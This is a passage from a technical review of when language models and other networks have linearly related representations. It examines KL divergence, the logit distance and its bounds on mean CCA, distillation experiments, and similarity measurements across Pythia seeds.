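The same permuted pairs show why a training loss near zero does not determine the embeddings when each distinct input has only one label. Nielsen and colleagues prove this as a corollary by making each input's top token its label. As ρ grows, the probability both models give the correct label approaches 1, but their embeddings stay far from linearly related.

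The two models can even have identical training losses. In the four-token example, both models give the top token the same probability, so if that token is the label, their losses are equal at every ρ. At ρ = 10, both losses are 0.00009 nats.

Since this loss has no exact minimiser, the usual argument that two optimal models must have the same distribution doesn't apply. Text satisfies the corollary's assumption to the extent that long contexts occur only once. But where several tokens are plausible, a training loss near zero is a sign of memorisation, so the corollary doesn't describe two models that are both close to the true distribution of unpredictable text.

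### Ten image classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks. They trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random seed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each classifier used ResNet18, a standard image network, to compute two-dimensional embeddings, and a small network to compute the unembeddings.

The images of each class formed a cluster, and the order of the clusters around the centre varied between seeds. "Automobile" was always next to "truck", and "cat" next to "dog", but "airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in five of the ten models and had "frog" between them in four others. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that some classes look so alike that separating them would hurt performance, while training can arrange the others in several equally good ways.

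In one model, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", while in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was only 0.55. Models with three and five dimensions also showed no connection between how close their test losses were and how similar their embeddings were. Some pairs with almost equal losses had quite different embeddings, and some with more unequal losses had more similar ones.

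The rearranged clusters resemble the permutation in the proof. But the KL divergence between the two models was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, about three times the per-token figure for Pythia seeds, even though there were only ten labels instead of 50,000 tokens. Nielsen and colleagues describe the distributions of these models as close in KL divergence, which is hard to accept for this pair. The models weren't close to an optimum either, since guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. The experiment shows that models with similar losses can have different representations, but not that trained models with a small KL divergence can.

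Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. Each class has only two neighbours, so some similar classes have to be separated, and training determines which. A language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a token can be close to many others at once.

### Ambiguous contexts

In the construction, every context has a single top token, and all predictions become nearly certain as ρ grows. Text is only partly this predictable. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured token entropy in chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and found it below 0.01 for about half the tokens and above 0.672 for only a fifth. A model's own reasoning is probably more predictable than human writing. Godey and Artzi found that on ordinary web text, the next-token entropy of Llama-3.1-8B varies widely and exceeds 5 in a noticeable share of contexts. If the unit is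 nats, an entropy of 5 is as uncertain as an even choice among about 150 tokens.

Ambiguous contexts can rule out a permutation by forcing the two models' predictions apart. Suppose "mat" and "rug" are equally likely after "she wiped her feet on the". The original four-token model can represent this with an embedding that points south-east, between the two. In the swapped model, "mat" and "rug" lie opposite each other, so any embedding that makes them equally likely also gives "floor" and "couch" at least half of the probability. The divergence between the two models in this context is at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the unembeddings are. If one context in ten is like this, the average divergence is at least about 0.07 nats.

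This constraint weakens quickly as the width grows. By a classical result in geometry, on shapes called cyclic polytopes, any number of points can be placed in m dimensions so that every set of up to m/2 of them forms a face of the shape they span. If a softmax model's unembeddings are at these points, the model can divide the probability among any such set of tokens in any proportions, leaving a negligible amount for all other tokens. The tokens can be assigned to the points in any order. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so m/2 is 2,048, well above 150. The kind of ambiguity found in text therefore does not exclude the failure in principle, though the lengths required might be enormous.

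Close agreement in predictions does limit how differently two models can represent text within a group of contexts. If two models agree closely on a set of contexts in which the same few tokens are plausible, they must also agree closely on the log-odds of those tokens, which fix part of each embedding up to a linear map. That map can differ between groups of contexts, so two models could be linearly related on cooking recipes and on football reports without a single linear map that works for both kinds of text.

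How well text determines the remaining logits depends on why most tokens never follow a given context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives two reasons: the sample is finite, and many tokens are not valid continuations. If a token is impossible, no finite logit is correct. If its probability is one in a million, its logit has a correct value, but estimating it directly would require the context to occur millions of times. A model can only infer the value from similar contexts, and the result depends on its architecture and training.

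### What training tends to find

Nielsen and colleagues note that just because such pairs exist does not mean training will produce them. Several results suggest that training tends to produce only some of the models that reach a similarly low loss.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied classifiers with more classes than dimensions. They fixed the length of all embeddings and unembeddings at 1 and divided the logits by a small temperature, which has the same effect as a large ρ. In this setting, training tends to spread the unembeddings so that each is as far as possible from the region spanned by the others. This does not determine which class gets which position, and the permutation changes that assignment. In their experiments, similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" tended to get nearby positions, and forcing a different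 assignment made the models worse. So training is more likely to reach some permutations than others, which fits the constant neighbours in the CIFAR-10 models.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out which part of the logits the next-token training loss determines. For tokens that follow a context in the training text, the lowest loss fixes the log-odds at their observed values. For tokens that never follow it, the loss keeps falling as their logits go to minus infinity, and many arrangements of the embeddings allow this. To approximate long gradient training, they then penalized the size of the embeddings and unembeddings and let the penalty shrink to zero. This selects one arrangement, up to rotation, which depends only on which tokens follow which contexts. The embeddings of contexts followed by the same set of tokens end up pointing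 in the same direction, even if the tokens' frequencies differ.

A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories came close to the predicted arrangement. It had a vocabulary of only 104 tokens and a width of 128, and training ran until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The analysis also assumes a width at least as large as the vocabulary. Real language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the result does not show that training leads them to a unique arrangement.

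Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove the selection for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so almost all networks with the lowest possible loss have layers that do not match. But the noise in stochastic gradient descent acts like a small penalty on the size of the gradients. Among the networks with the lowest loss, those that also minimise this penalty have matching representations, up to rotation and scale, even if their widths and depths differ. However, the noise removes only linear differences, which linear identifiability already allows, and the proof does not cover the nonlinear differences in the construction of Nielsen and colleagues.

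Nielsen and colleagues tested the effect of network size directly. They sampled points in a plane and labelled them by angle, with each label covering one slice of the plane and the slice opposite. They trained small networks with 20 seeds for each combination of label count (4, 6, 10 or 18) and hidden-layer width (16 to 256 units). The embedding always had two dimensions, so only the hidden layers varied in width. They kept only models with accuracy above 90 per cent.

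Wider networks had more similar representations, and the similarity varied less between seeds. Their output distributions were also closer, as measured by a distance that Nielsen and colleagues designed to avoid the weakness of KL divergence. Because the representations and the output distributions became more similar together, we can't tell from the experiment whether wide networks would have more similar representations than narrow ones at the same KL divergence. The accuracy filter also removed more of the narrow networks. With 10 labels, 9 of the 20 networks with 32 hidden units remained, compared with 19 of those with 256.

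Training a network to minimise KL divergence can still produce dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained student networks to reproduce a teacher network's probabilities on a similar toy task. The students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9 per cent, but the mean CCA between their embeddings and the teacher's was only 0.58.

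## Which kinds of closeness guarantee similar representations?

If two models' logits are close enough for every token, including the unlikely ones, their embeddings must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence gives the same guarantee only if no token has a very low probability, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the resulting bound is far too loose to use. Both results apply only to the last layer. Another theorem covers earlier layers, but it assumes perfect training.

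### The log-likelihood variance distance

Nielsen and colleagues (2025), whose permuted models showed that a small KL divergence is not enough, also defined a distance that avoids its weakness. Take a reference token y₀ and measure how much the log-odds of another token y vary across contexts:

$$\psi(y;p)=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)\big]}$$

The next step is to divide each model's log probabilities for y by that model's ψ, subtract one model's values from the other's, and take the standard deviation of the difference across contexts. The log-likelihood variance distance is the largest standard deviation found this way for any token, or for any context when tokens and contexts swap roles. Two further terms with a tiny weight ensure that the distance is zero only for equal distributions.

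The log-likelihood variance distance gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. In the simulated permuted pairs, it stayed at 1.32 as the unembeddings grew longer, while the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two representations is at most 2mε, where m is the width. To compute the dissimilarity, they take m log-odds from each model, standardise them, and find the pairs of directions along which the two sets vary together most strongly. The dissimilarity is 1 minus the average covariance along these pairs, so it is never more than 1.

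The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.00012 for a width of 4,096. If a token's log-odds have a standard deviation of 3 nats across contexts, the two models would have to agree on them to within about 0.0004 nats, and the same would have to hold for nearly every token in the vocabulary. Two Pythia seeds typically differ by about 0.36 nats on a token that one of them generates, roughly a thousand times as much.

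The bound was uninformative even for image classifiers of width 2. The two CIFAR-10 models with a mean CCA of 0.55 were 1.55 apart, which gives a bound of 6.2 on a quantity that can't exceed 1. In the experiments, the dissimilarity grew less than proportionally with the distance, so Nielsen and colleagues conjecture that a tighter bound exists.

### The logit distance

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues proposed a simpler measure. They first subtract the average unembedding from every unembedding, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The logits in each context then sum to zero. With u(x) for the vector of these centred logits, the squared logit distance is

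$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\big(u_y(x)-u'_y(x)\big)^2.$$

The formula averages over contexts but sums over tokens. If each of 50,000 centred logits differs by 0.1, the squared distance is 500 and the distance is about 22.

The logit distance depends only on the two models' predictions. For a single context with k tokens, and with p and q for the two models' probabilities, it compares the log-odds of every pair of tokens:

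$$\|u-u'\|^2=\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}-\log\frac{q_i}{q_j}\Big)^2$$

Statisticians who work with proportions call its square root the Aitchison distance. Unlike KL divergence, the logit distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It can be infinite if the logits have no upper limit.

The four-token example with "couch" and "rug" swapped shows how logit distance differs from KL divergence. With unembeddings of length 10, two of the four logits differ by 10 in every context, so the squared logit distance is 200, but the KL divergence is only 0.0005 nats. Longer unembeddings bring the KL divergence closer to zero but increase the logit distance.

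### The bound on mean CCA

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the logit distance limits how far two models' embeddings can be from a linear relation. The argument starts by fitting one model's embeddings as well as possible with a linear function of the other's:

$$f(x)=B\,f'(x)+\delta(x)$$

The residual δ(x) is uncorrelated with f′(x), so no linear function of f′(x) can cancel its effect on the logits. The average squared size of this effect is therefore at most the average squared logit distance.

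The canonical correlations r₁ to r_m show how well the two sets of embeddings match along each of m directions. Along direction i, the residual makes up a share 1 − r_i² of the variance. How much this affects the logits depends on how strongly the direction influences them. In the worst case, the directions that match badly are the ones with the least influence, which gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-r_i^2)\,\mu_i\le d_{\text{logit}}^2.$$

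Here μ₁ to μ_m are the nonzero eigenvalues of the logits' covariance matrix, from largest to smallest. They measure how much the logits vary across contexts along each direction. Replacing every μ_i by the smallest one gives a bound on mean CCA:

$$\text{mean CCA}\ge 1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

The same bound holds for the unembeddings. When the logit distance is zero, mean CCA is 1, as linear identifiability requires.

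In the four-token example, m is 2 and both eigenvalues are 100. The bound on mean CCA is 1 − 200/(2 × 100) = 0, while the true value is 0.5. As the unembeddings lengthen, the squared logit distance and the eigenvalues grow by the same factor, so the bound stays at zero however small the KL divergence becomes.

A few weak directions can make the mean CCA bound useless. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions that hardly affect any logit, so its μ_m is probably close to zero, and the bound would be uninformative even if the other 755 directions matched almost perfectly. The inequality with the sum is more useful here. If we keep only the j strongest directions, it gives

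$$\sum_{i=1}^{j}r_i^2\ge j-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{\mu_j}.$$

The sum also applies to models of different widths. A model of width m′ < m can match at most m′ directions, so its squared logit distance from the wider model is at least the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. The error of principal component analysis has the same form.

### A measure that includes the unembeddings

Mean CCA treats embeddings and unembeddings separately, although a prediction depends on both. Nielsen and colleagues give an example of two models that differ only by rotation, with the embeddings rotated by 45 degrees and the unembeddings by 45 degrees in the opposite direction. Mean CCA is 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings, yet the models predict different tokens.

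They also built two models with identical embeddings and a KL divergence of only 0.002, but the mean CCA between their unembeddings was 0.67. In some contexts two tokens are equally likely, because the embedding lies halfway between their unembeddings. Swapping those two unembeddings hardly changes the prediction.

To take both parts into account, Nielsen and colleagues use the matrix A = L^{−⊤}L′^⊤ from the proof of linear identifiability, which is constructed from a reference token and m other tokens. Different choices of tokens generally give different matrices, unless the two models have equal distributions, in which case every valid choice gives the same A. The linear identifiability dissimilarity, d_rep, is the root mean square of the error f(x) − A f′(x) over all contexts and all choices of tokens.

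For any one choice, the error is

$$f(x)-A f'(x)=L^{-\top}\big(L^{\top}f(x)-L'^{\top}f'(x)\big).$$

The bracket contains the differences between the two models' log-odds for the chosen tokens. Multiplying by the inverse of L^⊤ can enlarge them by a factor of at most one over the smallest singular value of L. Averaging over all choices gives

$$d_{\text{rep}}\le\sqrt{\frac{2m}{k-1}}\;\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

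where σ_min is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices L. There is also a lower bound of the same form with the largest singular value, so d_rep is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero.

The theorem requires L to be invertible for every choice of tokens, which is stricter than the diversity condition. Nielsen and colleagues note that random vectors in many dimensions very probably meet this requirement. But an invertible matrix can still be nearly singular, and σ_min is the worst case over all choices of tokens, of which GPT-2 Small has more than 10^1,700. The square root in the bound is only 0.17 for this model, but σ_min could be tiny.

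σ_min can't exceed the distance between the two closest unembeddings in the vocabulary, because each column of L is the difference between two unembeddings and a matrix's smallest singular value is never larger than the length of its shortest column. Under-trained tokens often have nearly identical unembeddings, so a few of them can make the bound useless. They can also inflate d_rep, because its average includes the choices that contain them. A large d_rep therefore doesn't rule out a good linear map between the embeddings.

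### Linearly encoded concepts

Much interpretability research uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property such as tense from a model's embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded if a probe gives exactly the right probability for each of its values in every context:

$$p_h(c\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W^{\top}f(x)+b\big)_c$$

If a concept is linearly encoded in one model, the logit distance limits how badly the best probe on the other model can do. We can write the probe's weights W as a combination of the first model's unembeddings. Let A be the matrix of coefficients in this combination (a different matrix from the A above). The average KL divergence between the concept's probabilities and those of the best probe on the second model is then at most

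$$\tfrac12\,\|A\|_{\text{op}}^2\;d_{\text{logit}}^2,$$

where the operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The proof builds a probe for the second model by applying the same coefficients to that model's own unembeddings.

Suppose a probe identifies past tense from the log-odds of "was" against "is". Its coefficients are one half and minus one half, and ‖A‖ is 1, so the bound is half the squared logit distance. A probe that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequencies of a two-valued concept has an average KL divergence of at most log 2, or about 0.69, so the theorem is informative only if the squared logit distance is below 1.39. Across 50,000 tokens, that allows a typical difference of about 0.005 per logit.

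The proof gives a stronger result for this probe than the theorem does, because the probe depends only on the logits of "was" and "is". Two models that assign the same log-odds to these two words share the concept, even if they differ on every other token. A small KL divergence forces the log-odds to be close in contexts where both words are likely, but not where neither is, such as after "the cat sat on the".

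### From KL divergence to logit distance

A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because the squared logit distance is at least twice the KL divergence. For the opposite direction, Nielsen and colleagues assume that both models give every token a probability of at least τ in every context, with τ below 1/3. Then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

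The factor 1/τ comes from the weights in the KL divergence. With t = p/q for the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token, one can write the divergence as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y q(y)\,\big(t\log t-t+1\big).$$

No term in this sum is negative, and the expression in brackets is at least (log t)² divided by 4(log τ)². The KL divergence weights each term by the token's probability q(y), but the logit distance is unweighted. Removing the weights in the proof requires the worst-case assumption that q(y) is as low as τ.

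In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the average probability is 0.00002, so τ can't be higher than that. At that value, the logarithm of τ is −10.8 and the factor in the bound is about 23 million. For a KL divergence of 0.3 nats per token, slightly less than that between two Pythia seeds, the squared logit distance is between 0.6 and 7,000,000.

The upper limit is even looser than the one that follows from the assumption about τ alone. If all probabilities are between 0.00002 and 1, two log probabilities can differ by at most 10.8, so the squared logit distance can't exceed 5.9 million, whatever the KL divergence. The KL-based upper limit is tighter than this only if the KL divergence is below kτ/4, which is at most 0.25 nats. If τ is one in a million, this threshold falls to 0.0125 nats.

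A useful model also cannot have a floor of exactly 0.00002, since all 50,000 tokens would need the same probability. A token whose logit is 21 below the highest one has a probability of less than one in a billion. The table shows how lower floors affect the guarantee. It assumes that each centred logit has a standard deviation of 2 across contexts and that this variation is spread evenly over all m directions, which is the best case for the mean CCA bound. A guaranteed mean CCA of 0.9 then requires a squared logit distance of at most 20,000.

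| Lowest probability of any token | Limit on squared logit distance at a KL of 0.3 | KL needed to guarantee a mean CCA of 0.9 | Reduction needed from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 7.0 million | 0.00085 | 350-fold |
| 1 in a million | 230 million | 0.000026 | 11,000-fold |
| 1 in a billion | 520 billion | 0.000000012 | 26 million-fold |

Even in this best case, the guarantee falls short by a factor of about 10,000 with a floor of one in a million, and by a factor of more than 10 million with a floor of one in a billion. The shortfall is larger when variation is spread unevenly, which is more realistic.

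A better proof could not remove the factor 1/τ. Nielsen and colleagues show this with an example that has two outcomes, one of which has probability 2τ in one model and τ in the other. Its log probability differs by 0.69 between the models, however small τ is, while the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences shrink in proportion to τ. Requiring a floor for only one of the models loosens the bound for each context by adding a term of 9KL²/τ².

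We can't infer from a KL divergence of 0.3 nats that two models have similar representations, but this isn't evidence that their representations differ. For models with the same vocabulary and width, such as the Pythia seeds, one could compute the logit distance directly instead.

### Distillation experiments

Nielsen and colleagues tested the logit distance in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The standard method minimises the KL divergence between the two. They compared it with training on the squared differences between the logits, and with training on the absolute differences. They used three datasets:

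- Synth has points on spiral arms in a plane, in seven classes. The networks have a width of 2.
- CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes. The networks have a width of 50, and the students are smaller than the teachers.
- SUB has generated images of birds from 33 species, each with one of 33 altered attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The networks have a width of 10.

For each dataset they trained five teachers, and five students of each kind per teacher. The table gives average results on test data.

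| Dataset | Student trained on | Accuracy | KL from teacher | Logit distance | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.046 | 77 | 0.58 |
| Synth | Absolute logit differences | 0.999 | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| Synth | Squared logit differences | 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | 0.492 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.77 |
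| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit differences | 0.493 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.929 | 0.65 | 373 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Absolute logit differences | 0.922 | 0.15 | 34 | 0.99 |
| SUB | Squared logit differences | 0.919 | 0.17 | 32 | 0.99 |

In every dataset, the students trained on logits had embeddings much closer to a linear image of the teacher's, with almost the same accuracy as the other students. The dissimilarity d_rep shows the same pattern. On SUB, it was 3,100 for students trained on KL divergence and 1.6 for those trained on squared logit differences. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 88 and 0.66. (For Synth, the paper gives both 49.5 and 6.07 for the students trained on KL divergence, but either is far above the 0.20 for squared logit differences.)

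The SUB experiments also test the theorem about concepts. The teachers learned both species and attributes, and a linear probe on their embeddings identified the attribute with 92 per cent accuracy. The students were trained only on the teachers' outputs for species. Probe accuracy was 75 per cent for students trained on absolute logit differences, 72 per cent for squared logit differences and only 6 per cent for KL divergence (guessing gives 3 per cent). The logits of the 33 species depend on all ten dimensions of the teacher's embedding, so they also carry information about the attribute. Much of this information is presumably in the logits of species to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and KL divergence gives those almost no weight.

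Nielsen and colleagues varied the students' width on SUB. The students trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on species at widths of 3 and above, but hardly learned the attributes at any width. The students trained on logits needed a width of 6 to match the teacher on species, and their accuracy on attributes rose considerably with width.

The experiments don't cleanly separate the two kinds of closeness. On Synth and SUB, the students trained on logits also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, which could explain some of their advantage. Only CIFAR-100 compares students with nearly equal KL divergences. There, mean CCA was 0.77 for the students trained on logits and 0.52 for those trained to minimise KL divergence, but a KL divergence of 1.3 is too large to count as close.

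None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, involves a language model. Nielsen and colleagues leave that to future work and warn that if a teacher's logits for unlikely tokens are mostly noise, a student trained on them will learn the noise. Under-trained tokens in a language model's vocabulary are likely to have such logits.

Ordinary pretraining resembles distillation with KL divergence, with the distribution of text as the teacher. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that separately pretrained models will be linearly related. But Nielsen and colleagues note that other researchers have observed such relations in networks trained with this loss, and suggest that early training may be one cause.

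### Near-identifiability and earlier layers

Nelson and colleagues relax the identifiability theorem in another way. They keep the assumption of perfect training but allow the representations to differ slightly. Let S be the set of all parameters that minimise the expected loss. A representation f is statistically ε-near-identifiable up to a class of maps H if, for any two parameter settings θ and θ′ in S, some map h in H satisfies

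$$\|f_\theta-h\circ f_{\theta'}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

The norm is the largest distance in any context, excluding contexts of probability zero, so keeping it small is a stricter requirement than keeping the average error small. H can be the class of invertible linear maps, rigid maps (rotations, reflections and shifts), or maps that only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. When ε = 0 and H is the class of invertible linear maps, the definition describes linear identifiability.

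The definition is useful for earlier layers, where exact linear identifiability fails. Write the network as g(f(x)), where f computes the middle layer and g does the rest. The limit that Nelson and colleagues place on how much g distorts local distances, known as a bi-Lipschitz condition, reads as follows for nearby points a and b:

$$\frac{\|a-b\|}{1+L}\le\|g(a)-g(b)\|\le(1+L)\,\|a-b\|$$

If two perfectly trained networks have the same outputs, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)) for every context, so applying g and then the inverse of g′ maps the first network's middle layer to the second's. Neither step distorts local distances much, and a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid one. The theorem therefore gives near-identifiability up to rigid maps, with an error ε proportional to √(2L + L²).

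The guarantee is useful only if L is very small. If we take the logits as the output, L is probably far too large for GPT-2 Small, because some directions of its last layer hardly affect the logits.

Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. The decoders had three layers, and the slope α of their activation function for negative inputs limited distortion to a factor of 1/α³. With α = 0.5 the factor is 8, and with α = 1 the decoder is linear and preserves distances. They trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on images of handwritten digits and found the best rigid map between each pair's representations. The representations matched better when the limit on distortion was tighter. These networks were not perfectly trained either, so the pattern can appear even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

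They also prove that independent component analysis can remove most of the remaining linear ambiguity. This method looks for directions along which the data are furthest from a normal distribution. If a representation is near-identifiable up to linear maps with error ε, applying the method makes it near-identifiable up to reordering and sign flips, with error Kε + K′ε². K and K′ depend on the covariance of the representation, among other things.

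All these results apply only to the exact minimisers in S. The tolerance ε allows for a mismatch between the representations of two perfectly trained models, but not for a model whose loss is above the minimum. If the loss has no exact minimiser, as when a model can memorise its training text or some continuations are impossible, S is empty and the definition holds trivially. Nelson and colleagues state that they don't treat finite samples or imperfect optimisation, though their framework could perhaps be extended to cover both.

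For next-token predictors and linear maps, the result can't be extended in general to let S include every model whose excess loss is below some threshold, however small, because the permuted models are counterexamples.

For earlier layers, one could instead require the two models' outputs to be close. If the outputs differ by at most η in every context, then one model's outputs determine the other's middle layer only to within about (1 + L)η, which would add to the error ε. However, a KL divergence averaged over a body of text can't establish that the outputs are close in every context.

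## How similar are the representations of real models across seeds, sizes and architectures?

Separately trained language models have clearly related representations, but the measurements so far don't establish the close linear match that the theorem predicts for models with equal distributions. Models are also similar where the theorem makes no such prediction, such as in middle layers and across different vocabularies, so part of the similarity must have other causes. Many similarity scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the number of contexts, the width of the models or the choice of layers.

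### What the theorem predicts for each comparison

If two models had equal distributions, the theorem's prediction would depend on the comparison:

| Comparison | Predicted relation |
|---|---|
| Last layer, same vocabulary and width | An invertible linear map, under the diversity condition |
| Last layer, same vocabulary, different widths | An invertible linear map between the parts of the embeddings that affect the logits |
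| Earlier layers | No exact linear map, only a rough match up to rotation if the later layers hardly distort distances |
| Different vocabularies | None |

A linear map can change distances and angles, so two models whose embeddings match after a rotation alone are more alike than the theorem requires. For the same reason, a low score on a measure that ignores only rotations doesn't contradict the theorem.

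### Four measures of similarity

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, review the many similarity measures in use. Four of them account for most of the evidence on language models:

| Measure | How it works | Changes that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Finds the most strongly correlated pairs of directions, one from each model, and averages their correlations | Any invertible linear map |
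| Procrustes | Rotates and rescales one model's vectors to fit the other's, then measures the remaining distance | Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling |
| Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) | Takes the dot products between all pairs of contexts in each model, centres them and compares the two tables | Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Counts how many of each context's k nearest neighbours are the same in both models | Any change that keeps each context's ranking of the others by distance |

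Only mean CCA ignores exactly the changes that linear identifiability allows. Linear CKA can be far too low for this purpose. In terms of the covariances between the two models' embeddings f and f′, it equals

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|\mathrm{Cov}(f,f')\|_F^2}{\|\mathrm{Cov}(f)\|_F\,\|\mathrm{Cov}(f')\|_F},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose the embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and a second model has the same embeddings with the first coordinate stretched tenfold. The two are linear images of each other, so mean CCA is 1, but CKA is 0.71. With 768 such coordinates, stretching a single one far enough would bring CKA below 0.04.

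CKA can also be far too high. Suppose two models share one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and each has another coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other model. CKA is then 0.9999, although one of the two coordinates in each model has no counterpart in the other and mean CCA is 0.5.

Nearest neighbours can change under a linear map too. If three contexts have embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). Tripling the first coordinate moves (1, 0) to (3, 0), so (0, 2) becomes the nearest.

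### Why held-out contexts are essential

Mean CCA and linear regression have the opposite weakness, because they are flexible enough to find a match between unrelated vectors. A linear map between two 768-dimensional spaces has 589,824 coefficients, enough to fit any 768 points in general position perfectly. If the two sets of vectors are pure noise, the best linear map for n contexts still explains about 768/n of the variance in those contexts, though it would explain none in new ones. The share explained is half with 1,536 contexts and about 8 per cent with 10,000.

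CCA can fit noise even more closely because it transforms both sets of representations to match each other. With 1,000 contexts and a width of 768, at least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1 whatever the data, so mean CCA can't fall below about 0.70. A trustworthy comparison therefore fits the map on one set of contexts and tests it on another, or at least uses many times more contexts than dimensions.

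A common partial remedy is SVCCA, which keeps only the directions in which each representation varies most and applies CCA to those. Roeder and colleagues used it because trained networks tend to have many low-variance directions that are mostly noise. But a linear map can turn a high-variance direction into a low-variance one, so SVCCA can drop a direction in one model and keep its counterpart in the other.

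### Early tests of linear identifiability

In 2020, Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem on real data as well as in their simulation with known labels. They twice trained a small word-prediction model of width 2 on a large collection of news text, and a fitted linear map brought the two sets of embeddings close together.

They then trained networks with 64-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10 photographs. Given an upper patch, each network had to pick out the lower patch from the same image. Mean CCA between runs rose during training. It was also higher with more training images and with more hidden units, which they varied from 64 to 8,192. One would expect these trends if models approach a shared optimum as the errors from finite data and limited capacity shrink.

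For language models, they compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They took the hidden states at every token from the last layer and three earlier layers, kept between 16 and 768 principal components, and averaged the SVCCA correlations over all pairs of models. The correlations were much stronger for the last layer than for the earlier ones.

The result fits the theorem, which constrains only the last layer. But the four models have different widths, and the theorem for unequal widths appeared only in 2024. The models also share an architecture and were developed together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their similar predictions from the effect of their similar design. The score uses only 16 components, so it covers a small part of each representation.

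### Two Pythia seeds

Nelson and colleagues compared models more directly, using the same layer of two 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their seed. They mapped one model's vectors onto the other's as closely as possible, first with a permutation of the coordinates (including sign flips), then with a rigid map (which here can also scale uniformly), and finally with any linear map. The table gives the average remaining distance as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

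| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Masked autoencoders learn to reconstruct hidden parts of their input. The models in one of the two pairs differ in size. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the Pythia models as excellent and as predicted by the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, but the figures don't justify either description.

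An error of 0.131 is hard to judge because errors are not usually measured relative to the largest distance. Suppose the representations lie, on average, a quarter of the largest distance from their centre. A map that ignored the context and always returned the centre would then have an error of 0.25, and the linear map would remove only about half of that error. If the average distance were half of the largest distance, the linear map would remove about three-quarters of the error. A few extreme contexts can also increase the largest distance and make every error look smaller.

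All the figures are also in-sample, and the linear map is fitted by ordinary least squares. The error on new contexts would be higher, by an amount that depends on how many contexts were used in the fit. The comparison includes only one pair of language models. Their linear error is about three to four times that of the masked autoencoders, although each pair's error is measured against a different reference.

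Allowing any linear map, instead of only a rigid one, reduces the error by only 13 per cent for the Pythia models, compared with 67 and 54 per cent for the autoencoders. This is also the reverse of what the theory suggests. For the last layer of a language model, the theorem allows any linear map, so a rotation might fit badly. For autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues' theorem predicts a nearly rigid relation. Overfitting could have exaggerated the autoencoders' gain.

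Overfitting is less likely to explain why the gain for Pythia is small, because a linear map has twice as many free coefficients as a rotation and so benefits more from overfitting. A rotation with uniform scaling captures most of whatever match there is between the two seeds. The linear identifiability theorem doesn't explain this, so something else in the training must favour it.

Single coordinates match poorly between models. Nelson and colleagues tried to align them with independent component analysis, which should remove the remaining rotation if the theory holds. For the Pythia models, this lowered the permutation error only from 0.219 to 0.202. So we shouldn't expect a claim about one coordinate of one model to hold for another seed, even if claims about directions do.

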